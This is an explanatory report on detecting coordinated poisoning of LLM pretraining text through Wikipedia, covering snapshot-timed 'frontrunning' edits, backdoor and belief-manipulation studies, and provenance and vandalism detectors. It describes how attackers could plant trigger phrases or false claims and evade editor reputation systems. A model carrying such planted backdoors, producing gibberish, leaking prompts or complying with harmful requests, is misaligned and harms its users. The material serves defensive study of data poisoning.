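# Using edit histories and provenance signals to detect coordinated poisoning of pretraining text

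## How wiki text becomes training data, and what an edit history records

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text called a corpus. Developers take most of that text from the public web, and nearly every corpus includes Wikipedia. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so anyone can try to use it to poison a model by placing text in the model's training data to change what the model later says or does.

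Wikis also keep unusually good records. MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, stores every saved version of a page as a separate revision, along with its time, author, comment and size. The public list of these revisions is the page's edit history. Information about where a text came from, who wrote it and how it changed, as distinct from its content, is called a provenance signal. A corpus builder could in principle use provenance signals to find coordinated manipulation before any model trains on the text, but the usual ways of preparing wiki text discard nearly all of them in the first two steps.

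### From a saved edit to a corpus

In an invented example, an account named Brookfield77 edits the English Wikipedia article on Tarnwick Solvents, a fictional company, late on 30 March 2026. The account replaces a paragraph about a court fine for dumping waste in a river with one sentence: "The company settled a regulatory matter in 2019." Readers see the new version at once.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, publishes full copies of each wiki, called snapshots or dumps. Since January 2026 it has published them monthly, following a decision recorded in *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. The 1 April snapshot therefore includes the Tarnwick sentence.

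Most of the edit history is lost at this step because of which file people download. A 2024 copy of Wikipedia's *Database download* page recommends a file with current revisions only ("this is probably what you want"), which expands to about 86 gigabytes. The files with all revisions expand to several terabytes, and the page advises against downloading them unless the reader can handle that much data. The recommended file contains the newest version of the Tarnwick article and the details of its last edit, but no record of the paragraph that was there a day earlier.

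Text extraction then removes the rest. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes how the developers took the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia and Wikibooks as of March 2023, stripped the markup with a program named WikiExtractor, and dropped every document of 25 words or fewer. The final mix holds 2.51 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) from these sources, or 0.04% of roughly 6 trillion. The report came out in December 2025, so a bad edit that was live when the text was copied in March 2023 could have reached a model released almost three years later, even if a volunteer removed it from Wikipedia the same afternoon.

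*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, uses only the most recent version of each page in the March 2025 snapshots. Its filters, which vary by source, examine only the text and target foreign-language text, scanning errors, toxic language, personal data such as phone numbers, and near-duplicate documents. The Tarnwick sentence would pass because it is polite, grammatical English. The deleted paragraph is a worse problem because a text filter cannot examine text that is missing.

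Many developers skip this work and download a ready-made dataset. Hugging Face, a hosting site for models and datasets, offers one whose records contain only an identifier, a web address, a title and the text. An earlier set also left out the references, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Wikipedia*, so a footnote to a company's own press release would be missing as well as the edit history. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, keeps somewhat more in its own dataset, including each article's modification date and a version record.

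The information can still be recovered, because the article's title survives, the snapshot date is usually on record, and the edit history stays public. A builder can rejoin the text to its history without downloading terabytes of old revisions, because the Wikimedia Foundation publishes the revision records separately. Wikimedia's *Analytics Datasets* include a monthly table of every revision since 2001, with accounts' edit counts and reverts already computed.

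### What one revision record holds

Here is the invented Tarnwick edit as a builder might reassemble it. The basic fields follow MediaWiki's export format (Debian's *Main Page* is a real example). The account's age and the later revert come from other records.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 30 March 2026, 23:41:07 UTC |
| Author | Brookfield77 (account nine days old, 11 earlier edits) |
| Comment | "fixed typo, tidied refs" |
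| Size | 16,910 bytes, a change of −1,330 |
| Parent revision | the version of 16 January 2026, 18,240 bytes |
| Later revert | 15 April 2026, by another editor |

The *time* shows that the edit was made about twenty minutes before the end of the day, and little more than a day before the April snapshot. One such edit is not evidence of poisoning, since somebody is always editing. A run of them just before each snapshot, or five accounts editing one neglected article within an hour, would be worth investigating. The investigation should also consider innocent explanations, the most common of which is breaking news.

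The *author* field links an edit to everything else the account has done. Analysts can use that history to compute an editor reputation, a score based mainly on whether the account's earlier contributions survived. Accounts that repeatedly edit the same obscure pages may be sockpuppets, which are multiple accounts that one person or firm runs while posing as independent people. A nine-day-old account is weak evidence by itself, because every honest editor's account was once that new.

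The *comment* is the author's own description of the edit and is easy to fake. It is most useful when it doesn't match the edit, such as when a edit described as a typo fix removes an entire paragraph. Identical odd phrasing across supposedly unrelated accounts can also reveal coordination. MediaWiki also records whether the author marked an edit as minor. According to a copy of its database definitions hosted by DragonFly BSD, many automated edits carry this mark.

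*Size change* is stored as a net figure, so it can hide how much text an edit removed. Brookfield77 removed 1,378 bytes and added 48, for a recorded change of −1,330. If the account had replaced the paragraph with 1,378 bytes of praise, the recorded change would have been zero. Deletion size, the amount of existing text an edit removed, is more useful. Here it is 1,378 bytes, or 7.6% of the page. Calculating it requires comparing the revision with its parent.

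The *parent revision*, the version the author started from, makes that comparison possible. Earlier revisions in the chain also show how long the lost paragraph had stood. Removing text that has survived years of other people's edits is more suspicious than removing recently added text.

The last field is the *revert*, an edit that undoes an earlier one and restores the previous text. Detectors rely on it most, and it is the only field in the record that depends on somebody else's judgement. An entry on Wikimedia Phabricator describes two ways that Wikimedia finds reverts. One method compares hashes, short fingerprints that match when two texts are identical; the other uses a tag that the software adds automatically. Both methods are imperfect. If the editor who restores the Tarnwick paragraph also corrects a date in it, the hash no longer matches any earlier version. If the editor restores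 the January text exactly, everyone who edited in between counts as reverted, including whoever fixed a comma on 5 April. A discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator also describes a fault in which a missing hash led the system to label three months of a page's edits as reverted.

Reverts can also come late. The Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, counted 467 million reverted revisions across all the foundation's wikis. Other editors had undone 55% of them within 48 hours, but 13% had stood for more than a year, and 35% were reverted in a later calendar month than the edit. These figures cover every kind of page and include small dictionaries where nearly all reverts cross a month boundary, probably because of bots, so the delay on English Wikipedia articles is probably shorter. Still, a builder working on 1 April finds no revert beside the Tarnwick edit, because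 the revert comes two weeks later.

A revert label marks only the edits that other editors noticed and cared enough to undo. If nobody watches the Tarnwick page, the edit counts as good indefinitely.

### How little text poisoning takes

Whether this matters depends on how much text an attacker needs. Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models from scratch to test whether poison from pretraining survives post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a helpful and harmless chatbot (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2025, first released in October 2024). Their models had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each one on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, and then applied two standard kinds of post-training.

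The team tried four attacks. Three were backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. These behaviours were producing gibberish, repeating a private prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth attack, belief manipulation, needed no trigger. It taught models to prefer one product to another or to make false factual comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas.

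Three of the four attacks had measurable effects after post-training. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and the poisoned models looked normal without it. The attack still persisted when the researchers lowered the dose to 0.001% of the data. Belief manipulation consistently shifted the models towards the attacker's answers on questions they had not seen in training. The harmful-requests attack failed, apparently because the models never learned to answer such requests coherently, even before any safety training.

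Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could reach such doses through Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus for the original OLMo model, and earlier work on edits timed to snapshots had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of the corpus. But Wikipedia's share in *Olmo 3* is only 0.04%, so the same attacker would control less than 0.003% of that corpus, far below the 0.1% that most of the experiments used.

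Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that, at least for simple backdoors, an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more clean text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

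The two studies' results are closer than they first appear when both doses are counted in tokens. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. The lowest dose that clearly worked for Zhang and colleagues was 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or one million, and a tenth of that was not clearly enough. Both results put the threshold for a gibberish backdoor somewhere in the hundreds of thousands of tokens.

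Souly and colleagues tested only two simple behaviours in pretraining, producing gibberish and switching from English to German. They did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and in the language-switch experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Zhang and colleagues did test post-training, but they pretrained their models on only about 5% of the data used in a full run.

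On a wiki, the form of the poison matters as much as the amount. Readers would easily notice random characters in 250 articles. Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as conversations between a user and an assistant, which would look almost as odd in an encyclopedia. Belief manipulation in ordinary prose would blend in, but nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough for it. Zhang and colleagues tested belief manipulation only at 0.1% of the training data, or 100 million tokens. They spread those tokens over 100 comparisons, so each false belief got perhaps a million if the split was even. For Wikipedia, the most important open questions are how few tokens would be enough and whether encyclopedic sentences work as well as mock conversations.

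### Four things a detector might look for

"Manipulation" covers several activities that leave different marks in an edit history, and a detector that does well on one may be useless on another.

Vandalism is an edit made to damage a page. It tends to be crude, such as a blanked section, an insult, or a nonsense date. Other editors usually revert it quickly, so revert labels identify it well.

Wikipedia's terms of use forbid undisclosed paid editing. The client wants the text to last, so a competent paid editor writes smoothly, cites sources and avoids disputes with other editors. Any single revision may look fine, and any evidence tends to be in the pattern of edits across accounts and pages.

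In coordinated political editing, a group pushes one view of a subject across many articles. Its members may be volunteers or government employees, and each edit may be defensible on its own. These groups are hard to tell apart from honest enthusiasts, who also cluster. People who care about a war, a religion or a football club edit the same pages at the same times and back each other up in disputes.

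Text aimed at models only has to stay on the wiki until the next snapshot, even if it persuades no one or is never read. An attacker might put a trigger phrase on hundreds of pages that nobody visits, or repeat one false claim in many places.

The Tarnwick edit fits at least two of these. A public relations firm could have made it to please readers or to improve chatbots' answers about the company, and the record would be identical. The motive may hardly matter to the builder, since the court fine is missing from the corpus in both cases. But it matters a good deal for deciding which signals to trust, because a detector trained on vandalism will look for crude edits.

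### Measuring a detector

Four numbers describe how well a detector works. *Recall* is the share of bad edits that it flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate edits that it wrongly flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged edits that really are bad. The *base rate* is the share of all edits that are bad before anyone applies a detector. One formula ties them together:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

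The numerator is the proportion of all edits that are both bad and flagged. The denominator is that proportion plus the proportion of all edits that are legitimate but flagged.

Low precision, meaning that few of a detector's flags are correct, is mainly a result of how rare the targeted edits are. If we assume that 5% of edits are vandalism, a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 81%. A coordinated campaign might account for only one edit in 10,000. By xcollazo's count, English Wikipedia received 174,012 revisions on 15 March 2026, so about 17 of that day's edits would belong to the campaign. The same detector would catch 14 of them and also flag about 1,740 legitimate edits, which lowers its precision to 0.8%. Raising precision to 50% at the same recall would require a false positive rate of roughly one in 12,500.

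Low precision is tolerable for a while if a person reviews the flags by hand. It is not tolerable in a filter that automatically deletes whatever it flags, unless the builder is willing to lose a hundred good edits for every bad one.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which edits are bad. When the test labels come from reverts, recall measures only the detector's success on manipulation that editors caught. If a detector flags the Tarnwick edit and no editor ever reverts it, the evaluation counts a false positive, which understates the detector's precision.

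## Malicious edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots

Zhang and colleagues took their estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues. Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could already change the training data, and examined how much harm would follow. Carlini and colleagues asked whether someone with little skill or money could get bad text into a dataset.

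Anyone can vandalise a Wikipedia article, but editors undo a lot of vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before anyone copies the page. A snapshot, however, never changes after publication. If a false sentence is live when Wikimedia copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live site ten minutes later. An attacker who knew the copying time could make the edit just beforehand, and it would only need to last a few minutes. Carlini and colleagues named this attack frontrunning, because the malicious edit gets into the snapshot before moderators remove it.

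In 2022, Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month, and a full run took nearly a day. Several jobs worked through the articles in a fixed order, at a pace that barely changed between runs, and Wikimedia published each run's progress. This let the team predict most articles' copying times to within about half an hour.

Precise timing matters for text that editors are likely to notice. The invented Tarnwick edit didn't depend on it, because nobody undid the edit for sixteen days and it could have been made at almost any hour in the fortnight before the snapshot.

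### What Carlini and colleagues measured

Carlini and colleagues used existing Wikipedia edits to estimate how long bad text stays live. They made no edits of their own because they considered it unethical to vandalise pages and time the response, though that would have been the most direct experiment. They took 18 months of edits, from January 2021 to June 2022, and found reverts by searching the edit comments for words such as "revert" and "rv". They assumed that each revert undid the edit immediately before it, and counted the time between the two as how long the bad text had been live.

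About 32% of reverts came more than an hour after the edit. The team chose an hour because it combined two errors of roughly 30 minutes each, one in predicting when an article would be copied and the other in estimating when it had been copied. The second error arose because Wikimedia doesn't publish the copying time for each article.

The estimate for English Wikipedia is much lower than 32% because a timed edit can also fail by arriving too late, after the article's turn has passed. The calculation was roughly this:

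share exposed = average over all articles of (chance that nobody has yet reverted the edit) × (1 if the edit came before the copying, 0 if it may have come after)

Both factors use the worst case for the attacker, so an edit that might have missed the copying counts as a miss. The result was 6.5%, and most of the drop from 32% seems to come from articles whose copying times were too uncertain to count.

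The 6.5% figure is an average success rate for one attempt at every article. To poison that much of Wikipedia, an attacker would have to edit the whole encyclopedia in about a day. English Wikipedia had 7.6 million articles in May 2026, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*. xcollazo counted 174,012 revisions by all editors on one day in March, so one edit per article would be more than forty times that day's total. Carlini and colleagues concede that rate limits and IP address bans would probably keep an attacker well below 6.5%. The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference also wanted more discussion of whether poisoning would remain feasible at scale.

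A small attack is more plausible. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create simple backdoors. At a 6.5% success rate, an attacker would need about 3,850 attempts to land that many, or 2% of a day's edits. That is feasible, but the edits would be conspicuous if only a few accounts made them.

Some of the other assumptions also favour the attacker. The team picked the best timing with hindsight, although they thought that an attacker with more historical data could do about as well. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that the team also did not follow the poisoned text past the snapshot, through the extraction and quality filters that determine what enters a corpus. Those filters might remove gibberish, but they probably would not remove a false sentence in encyclopedic prose, since developers often train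 quality classifiers to favour text that resembles Wikipedia.

Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The calculation allows one attempt per article, but an attacker could keep restoring the same text each time editors revert it. It also treats every article as equally well watched.

### Other languages

The team repeated the analysis on 35 other language editions and found 22 of them more exposed than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The 22 editions were more exposed mainly because their copying times were easier to predict. A small wiki takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so its copying times vary less.

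These figures are looser than the English one because nobody on the team was an active contributor to any edition, and their lists of revert words caught only some of the reverts in each language. Some of the low results may also be artefacts, because on wikis with few edits, such as the Slovak and Slovenian ones, the method could not determine the copying times and returned a very small lower bound regardless of how quickly volunteers there react.

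Still, the direction is worrying, because multilingual models often depend more on Wikipedia than English models do. Google trained multilingual BERT, an early language model, entirely on the 104 largest Wikipedias.

### How long bad edits stay up

All of these estimates depend on how quickly editors revert edits, and measurements of that speed vary greatly. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) covers only bots that revert other bots.

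| Source | Reverts covered | Time to revert |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | English Wikipedia, 2021–22, found through edit comments | 50% within 5 minutes, 68% within an hour, 90% within a day |
| xcollazo | All wikis since 2001, exact restorations of earlier text | 55% within 48 hours, 70% within 30 days, 77% within 90 days, 87% within a year |
| *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* | Bots reverting bots, articles only | median 62 days overall, 138 days in English |

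Part of the disagreement comes from method. If a vandal edits a page three times and someone undoes all three edits at once, Carlini and colleagues measure the delay from the third edit. They acknowledge that this makes reverts look faster than they are. xcollazo's count makes them look slower because it includes bots. On English Wikipedia, the median delay before one bot reverted another rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016, which helps explain the long tail in xcollazo's figures.

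None of these measurements isolates well-written poison. It would look like good-faith edits, so it would probably last longer than the crude vandalism that editors undo within minutes. The 32% that Carlini and colleagues found for reverts in general may therefore understate the share of well-written poison that would survive an hour.

### Random order and holding periods

Carlini and colleagues also described a weakness involving expired web domains, for which they recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of every file so that downloaders can check that nothing has changed. Hashes do not help with Wikipedia, because the snapshot is a faithful copy of a page that was briefly wrong. Their two proposals for Wikipedia change the timing instead.

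The first is to copy the articles in random order over a fixed period, T. An attacker then can't know when a given article's turn will come. If editors remove the bad text after Δ hours, it gets into the snapshot only if the turn falls within those hours, which has a probability of Δ/T. The protection is whatever remains:

protection = 1 − Δ/T

Carlini and colleagues put the average time to catch vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. Over a 24-hour snapshot run, the protection is 1 − 2.5/24, or about 89.5%.

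That is probably optimistic. By the team's figures, 10% of reverts take more than a day and another 22% take between an hour and a day, so the average is above 2.6 hours. Based on those figures alone, random order would keep out between 67% and 89% of the edits that somebody eventually reverts. The low end assumes that the 22% take nearly a full day, and the high end assumes that they take just over an hour.

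Protection on individual pages also differs widely from the average. It is 50% where editors take 12 hours to notice a malicious edit, and zero where they take a day or more. Protection is also weaker if the attacker has spare accounts ready to restore the text after each revert.

The other proposal is for Wikimedia to hold each snapshot for a while and apply any reverts made in that time before publishing it. Only corrections from trusted editors should count, since an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to strip out good text. Half of the reverts arrive within five minutes and 90% within a day, so extending the wait from five minutes to a day cuts the share of vandalism that survives from 50% to 10%. The only real drawback is that the snapshot is a day older, which matters little for a file that comes out monthly and may stay in use for years. A corpus builder could get much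 the same effect without Wikimedia's help by choosing older revisions.

Waiting helps less by xcollazo's broader count. After 48 hours, 45% of the edits that someone eventually reverts would still be in the text, and after 30 days, 30% would be. The rates for English articles probably fall between the two sets of figures.

Neither defence has to identify attackers, so neither can misclassify an honest editor as one. A holding period drops good edits that a trusted editor reverts by mistake, but the revert also removes those edits from the live article.

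The percentages above for both defences are shares of the edits that somebody eventually reverted, so they leave out edits that nobody reverts. The Tarnwick sentence was live for sixteen days, so a 24-hour run would have copied it whatever order it processed the articles in. A one-day hold would have ended about two weeks before the revert. A fifteen-day hold would have caught it, but only because an editor eventually looked at the page, and no hold is long enough if nobody ever does. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and expect attackers to move to quiet articles and language editions with few editors, or to make gradual changes that seem valid to a human reviewer.

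### What Wikimedia has changed since

Before publishing, Carlini and colleagues described the attack to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged the weakness. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of its snapshot system, though apparently for other reasons.

Wikimedia dropped its mid-month snapshot run in January 2026. The run due on 20 January never started, and one user complained on Wikimedia Phabricator that the unannounced change had broken existing workflows. Monthly snapshots give an attacker half as many chances, but a bad edit that gets in now stays in the newest snapshot for a month.

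The change in how Wikimedia assembles the files matters more. The new system writes them from a central table that holds the current revision of every page on every wiki, rather than visiting articles one after another. Wikimedia updates this table daily, processing about 25 terabytes each time, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. The article-by-article timetable behind the 2023 estimate should therefore no longer apply to the new files, and the 6.5% shouldn't be carried over to them without a fresh measurement. The date is still predictable because Wikimedia Phabricator lists the export for the 1st of each month.

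None of the public records of this work mentions poisoning, random order or waiting for reverts. On Wikimedia Phabricator, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* lists the aims as guaranteed service levels and retiring the old system. An earlier planning entry there aimed to halve the time a monthly dump takes, and *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, also there, allowed a delay of at most two days before publication. A one-day holding period would fit within that limit, but the engineers were trying to make snapshots faster.

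An August 2026 copy of the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page marks the old text files as deprecated and directs people to the new ones. But according to a reply on Wikimedia Phabricator, the old system will keep producing the file of current articles, which is the usual starting point for a training corpus, and there is no plan to remove it. If the old system still copies articles in the same order, anyone who uses that file is still exposed to the 2022 weakness.

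A small experimental Wikimedia Foundation service that publishes only new revisions has the closest thing to a built-in delay. Each run records the highest revision number as of 12 hours before it started. The foundation gives no reason for the gap, and a delay offers protection only if someone also applies the reverts.

Builders have more choice about where to get the text than they had in 2023. Wikimedia Enterprise lets anyone with a free account request a fresh snapshot every month, and its records on Hugging Face include an estimate of each revision's risk of being reverted. If builders chose their own dates for taking copies, outsiders would find it harder to predict when the text will be copied. But Wikimedia Enterprise reports that most builders still download an ordinary dump.

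### Whether anyone has tried it

When they wrote, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They searched two image datasets for signs that someone had bought expired domains to swap the images. Only one domain in one of the datasets fit the pattern, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They didn't run a similar search on Wikipedia's edit history, and none of the later poisoning studies described so far reports a timed attack there.

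People are trying to poison training data by other routes. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Poison Fountain, a web service that supplies invented facts and broken code for website owners to feed to crawlers. The researchers collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026, and 98% were unique. Someone who controls a website doesn't have to time changes to avoid moderators, which may be one reason why timed attacks on Wikipedia haven't turned up.

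Investigators could search for successful timed edits by looking for revisions that were the newest when the page was copied and were reverted soon afterwards. Ordinary vandalism can produce the same pattern by chance, so the search would need a baseline. xcollazo found 8,931 revisions on English Wikipedia on 15 March 2026 that restored an earlier version exactly. If each undid one edit that had been live for 2.5 hours, about 930 such edits were live at any given moment, and a snapshot would have included them all. The real number is probably higher, since 2.5 hours looks too short. A campaign that got 250 poisoned pages into a snapshot would raise the count by about a quarter, which might be noticeable when comparing one month's snapshot with the next, but 20 pages would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

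## How WikiTrust and the PAN contests tested edit-history signals

A holding period delays all edits equally so that somebody can revert the bad ones. Years earlier, researchers had tried a more selective approach, scoring each edit by who made it and how much of it survived. The most ambitious such system was WikiTrust, developed at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Its designers wanted to catch ordinary vandals and weren't thinking about language models. But one use of WikiTrust was to pick a clean revision of each article for a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which is nearly the same task a corpus builder faces.

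### Reputation from surviving text

*A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) computes authors' reputations from the edit history alone, whereas most reputation systems, such as eBay's, ask users to rate each other. Authors gain reputation when later editors keep their work and lose reputation when later editors undo it. Later editors therefore rate earlier authors, knowingly or not, and edits by people with a high reputation count for more.

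The verdict on an edit depends on whether it moved the page towards the judge's version or away from it:

verdict = (distance from the page before the edit to the judge's version − distance from the page after the edit to the judge's version) / size of the edit

Distances are in words. An edit that the judge kept in full gets +1, and one that the judge undid completely gets −1. In simplified form, the author's reputation then changes by:

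change = verdict × size of the edit × log(1 + judge's reputation)

New accounts start at 0.1, which gives their verdicts a weight of about 0.1. Reputation stops at 22,026, where the weight is 10.

Take a simpler version of the invented Tarnwick case, with three editors and four revisions. Ada (reputation 19) adds a 100-word paragraph about the court fine. Brookfield77 (0.1) deletes it, Cleo (147) restores it, and Ada then adds 20 words elsewhere on the page. With sizes in hundreds of words, the scores after each revision are:

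| Revision | Verdicts | Judge's weight | Ada | Brookfield77 | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ada adds the paragraph | none yet | – | 19 | 0.1 | 147 |
| 2. Brookfield77 deletes it | Ada −1 | 0.1 | 18.9 | 0.1 | 147 |
| 3. Cleo restores it | Ada +1, Brookfield77 −1 | 5.0 | 23.9 | 0 | 147 |
| 4. Ada adds 20 words | Brookfield77 −1, Cleo +1 | 3.2 | 23.9 | 0 | 150.2 |

Brookfield77's deletion barely hurts Ada, while Cleo's restoration takes away all the reputation that Brookfield77 had. Reputation can't go below zero.

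The full system has a second rule that only adds reputation, which authors gain for new words that are still on the page up to ten revisions later. The system also detects restored text, so Cleo gets no credit for writing Ada's paragraph. Penalties for undone edits are about 19 times heavier than in the simplified formula, and long edits gain less reputation per word than short ones. Adler and de Alfaro chose these values because they best predicted which edits would last on the Italian Wikipedia, then checked them on the French one.

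The formula's weakness is that it treats leaving an edit in place as approving it. If a passer-by had fixed a comma after revision 2 and left the deletion alone, the formula would have given Brookfield77 a verdict of +1. On a page that nobody watches closely, honest editors who fix commas raise the reputation of whoever tampered with it.

Sockpuppets could raise each other's WikiTrust reputation by leaving each other's text in place, although new accounts would gain very little at first. WikiTrust's developers later worked out rules that prevent coordinated accounts from gaining extra reputation. Such rules don't help against established editors who share a bias, because these editors sincerely approve of each other's text and their judgments carry a lot of weight.

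On the French Wikipedia, later editors almost completely undid 5.7% of all editing by registered accounts within a few revisions, measured in words changed. For accounts in the bottom fifth of the reputation scale, the figure was about four times as high, at 23.9%, but more than three quarters of their work was not undone in this way. Much of it came from newcomers. Adler and de Alfaro had to give newcomers about the same score as proven offenders, because an offender could otherwise escape a low score by registering again.

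When Adler and de Alfaro used a much cruder measure, the number of past edits by each account, precision fell only from 23.9% to 21.6% and recall from 32.2% to 28.3%. They argued that edit counts worked only because nobody was trying to inflate them. That concern reasonably applies to poisoning, since an attacker can make a few hundred harmless spelling corrections first.

### The PAN contests

Adler and de Alfaro mostly measured whether edits survived, but good edits often don't survive. Comparing detectors fairly required edits that people had judged directly. PAN, a series of research contests in text forensics, provided them in 2010 and 2011.

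*Overview of the 1st International Competition on Wikipedia Vandalism Detection* (Potthast, Stein and Holfeld, 2010) describes the first corpus, which holds 32,452 edits to 28,468 articles, sampled from a week of English Wikipedia's logs. The organisers paid 753 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label the edits. At least three people reviewed each edit, with more than 190,000 votes in total. They identified 2,391 of the edits, or 7.4%, as vandalism. The 2011 corpus added 29,949 edits, split almost evenly between English, German and Spanish, and 9.4% of these were vandalism.

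These labels don't depend on whether a Wikipedia editor noticed the edit, which is an advantage over revert labels. But we can learn little from them about disguised manipulation. *Wikipedia Vandalism Detection* (Mola-Velasco, 2011) quotes Wikipedia's definition of vandalism, which covers only deliberate attempts to damage the encyclopedia's integrity. A stranger shown the Tarnwick edit would have little reason to label it vandalism.

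Nine teams entered the 2010 contest. The organisers ranked them by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random bad edit above a random good one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mola-Velasco's detector, which relied mainly on the wording of edits, won with 0.922, and WikiTrust came second with 0.904.

AUROC can make detectors look better than they are when the target is rare, so the close scores can be misleading. Another measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold moves from catching almost nothing to catching everything. Random guessing scores about the base rate. By this measure, Mola-Velasco's detector scored 0.665 and WikiTrust 0.493, and WikiTrust dropped to third. Potthast and colleagues concluded that they shouldn't have relied on AUROC alone. The two measures can differ even more. *Overview of the Wikidata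 Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2017) reported an AUROC of 0.947 and a precision-recall area of 0.458 for the best entry in a contest on Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of structured facts.

WikiTrust's developers also left out author reputation, its main signal, when they entered the contest. They did so because WikiTrust stored only each author's current reputation, which by then reflected months of behaviour after the test edits.

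### Which signals worked, alone and together

Three of the leading groups then pooled their detectors. Adler, de Alfaro and colleagues (2011), in *Wikipedia Vandalism Detection*, combined WikiTrust, Mola-Velasco's system and STiki, a tool that used details such as timing and location to direct volunteers to suspicious edits. They sorted the features into four classes:

- Metadata includes the comment's length, the time since the page last changed, and the change in page size.
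- Text features need the edit's characters but no knowledge of the language, such as the share of capital letters.
- Language features use word lists, for example of insults and first-person pronouns.
- Reputation covers the past record of the editor, the article, its category and the editor's country, along with WikiTrust's scores for individual words.

They tested each class on the 2010 corpus in two settings. Immediate detection uses only what is known when the editor saves the page. Historic detection also uses what happened to the page afterwards. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve.

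| Features | Immediate | With hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Metadata | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Text | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Reputation | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Metadata + text | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Metadata + text + language | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Metadata + text + reputation | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| All four | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Reputation was the best single class of features for judging an edit at the moment it was made. When information from after the edit was also available, reputation added almost nothing to metadata and text. Adler and colleagues suggest that vandals edit anonymously or discard their accounts, so an account's past hardly matters once the community's reaction is known. Most of the useful later information was some form of that reaction. The improvement in the language class, for instance, came entirely from checking whether the next edit's comment mentioned a revert.

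A corpus builder always has some hindsight, because the text is weeks or years old by the time anyone trains on it. But hindsight helps only with edits that somebody reacted to. For an edit that nobody noticed, the left-hand column is more realistic, and even those results apply only if the edit looks like vandalism.

At one threshold, the combined immediate detector had 80% recall and 75% precision. With vandalism at 7.4% of edits, this implies a false positive rate of about 2.1%. If a campaign made up one edit in 10,000, precision would fall to about 0.4% at the same recall. A stricter threshold gave 30% recall at 99% precision, or about one false alarm per 4,100 legitimate edits. Against the same campaign, roughly one flag in nine would be correct. That precision is good enough for human review, but the detector would probably catch fewer than 30% of the edits in a campaign written in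 careful prose.

False positives do less harm if the builder replaces a suspect revision instead of deleting the article. Adler, de Alfaro and Pye (2010), in *Detecting Wikipedia Vandalism using WikiTrust*, tuned one version of their detector for this purpose. It used hindsight and treated a missed case of vandalism as 50 times worse than a false alarm. It rejected 92.4% of the vandalism in the test set and 19.8% of the good edits. That false positive rate would be far too high for a tool that reverts edits, but here the builder only falls back on a slightly older version of the page. The Wikipedia 0.8 project used WikiTrust in this way to choose revisions for a DVD selection of articles.

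The 2011 contest also let systems use evidence that appeared after an edit. West and Lee (2011) built the winning system, which they describe in *Multilingual Vandalism Detection using Language-Independent & Ex Post Facto Evidence*. They found that four of the five most informative features in each language relied on such evidence. Most of these measured, in different ways, whether someone had reverted the edit. One less obvious signal was growth in the editor's discussion page within an hour of the edit, since other editors leave warnings there.

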